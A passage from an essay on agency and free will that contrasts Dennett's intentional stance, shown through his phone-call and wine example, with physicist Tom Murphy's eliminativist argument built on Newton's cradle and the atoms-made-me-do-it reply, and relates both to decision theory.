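Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. When we take the *intentional stance* towards something, we predict what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims and acting rationally on them. In one of his examples, a woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. Martians with unlimited computing power could make the same prediction by calculating the paths of all the particles. But Dennett thought they would have missed something real if they never saw that countless other arrangements of particles would also have brought two people and some wine to the house.

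Talk of agents is useful because it fits something in the world, which improves on shminux's suggestion that agents are merely useful. The woman's phone call helps people predict a car's arrival only because people regularly do what they have agreed to do. The sailor's belief in a ship, by contrast, may keep him rowing whether or not there is one.

The row of digits is just as compressible for a Martian as for us, even if the Martian has no need to compress it. This answers an eliminativist who might say that short descriptions matter only to creatures with poor memories. A greater limitation of Dennett's account is that the intentional stance is a method of prediction. The eavesdropper can use it to foresee that the husband will buy wine, but the husband still has to decide which bottle to get, and he can't do that by predicting his own choice. Dennett's account supports the view that there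 are agents for decision theory to advise, but it doesn't settle what the advice should be.

### An eliminativist's reply

The physicist Tom Murphy would not take any of this as evidence that people are special. In Do the Math's *Decisions, Decisions*, he argues that either electrons and bats decide by the same rules or neither can make free decisions. One of his examples is Newton's cradle, a row of hanging steel balls. If you lift three of five balls and let them go, three swing out at the other end, as if the device had counted them. Conservation of energy and momentum allows no other outcome. Murphy thinks that people have no more freedom than the balls, but that human behaviour is too complicated for us to see how physics produces it.

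Murphy recognises a difference between an ant and a hurricane, which he calls feedback. An ant's decisions affect whether it survives and reproduces, so evolution has shaped how ants respond to their surroundings. A hurricane that changes course doesn't pass on its way of turning to later hurricanes. This difference seems to be a real pattern of the kind Dennett described. When a reader objected that people do make choices, Murphy replied that he didn't deny this but insisted that physics generates all of those choices. He wants to eliminate the idea of a self that is separate from the body and controls it. Yudkowsky, Drescher and List don't believe in such a self either.

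Murphy also has an answer for people who worry that nobody could be held responsible. He says that if he committed a murder and pleaded that his atoms made him do it, he wouldn't be surprised if the judge and jury replied that *their* atoms demanded the death penalty. Shminux quotes lines by the writer Ambrose Bierce that make a similar joke, in which an officer agrees with a philosopher that there is no free will and says he hangs people because he must.

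The joke works as a reply to the murderer, who can't use physics to excuse himself without excusing the jury too. It doesn't help a juror who hasn't made up her mind. Even if she accepts that her atoms will produce the verdict, she still has to consider whether the witness was lying.
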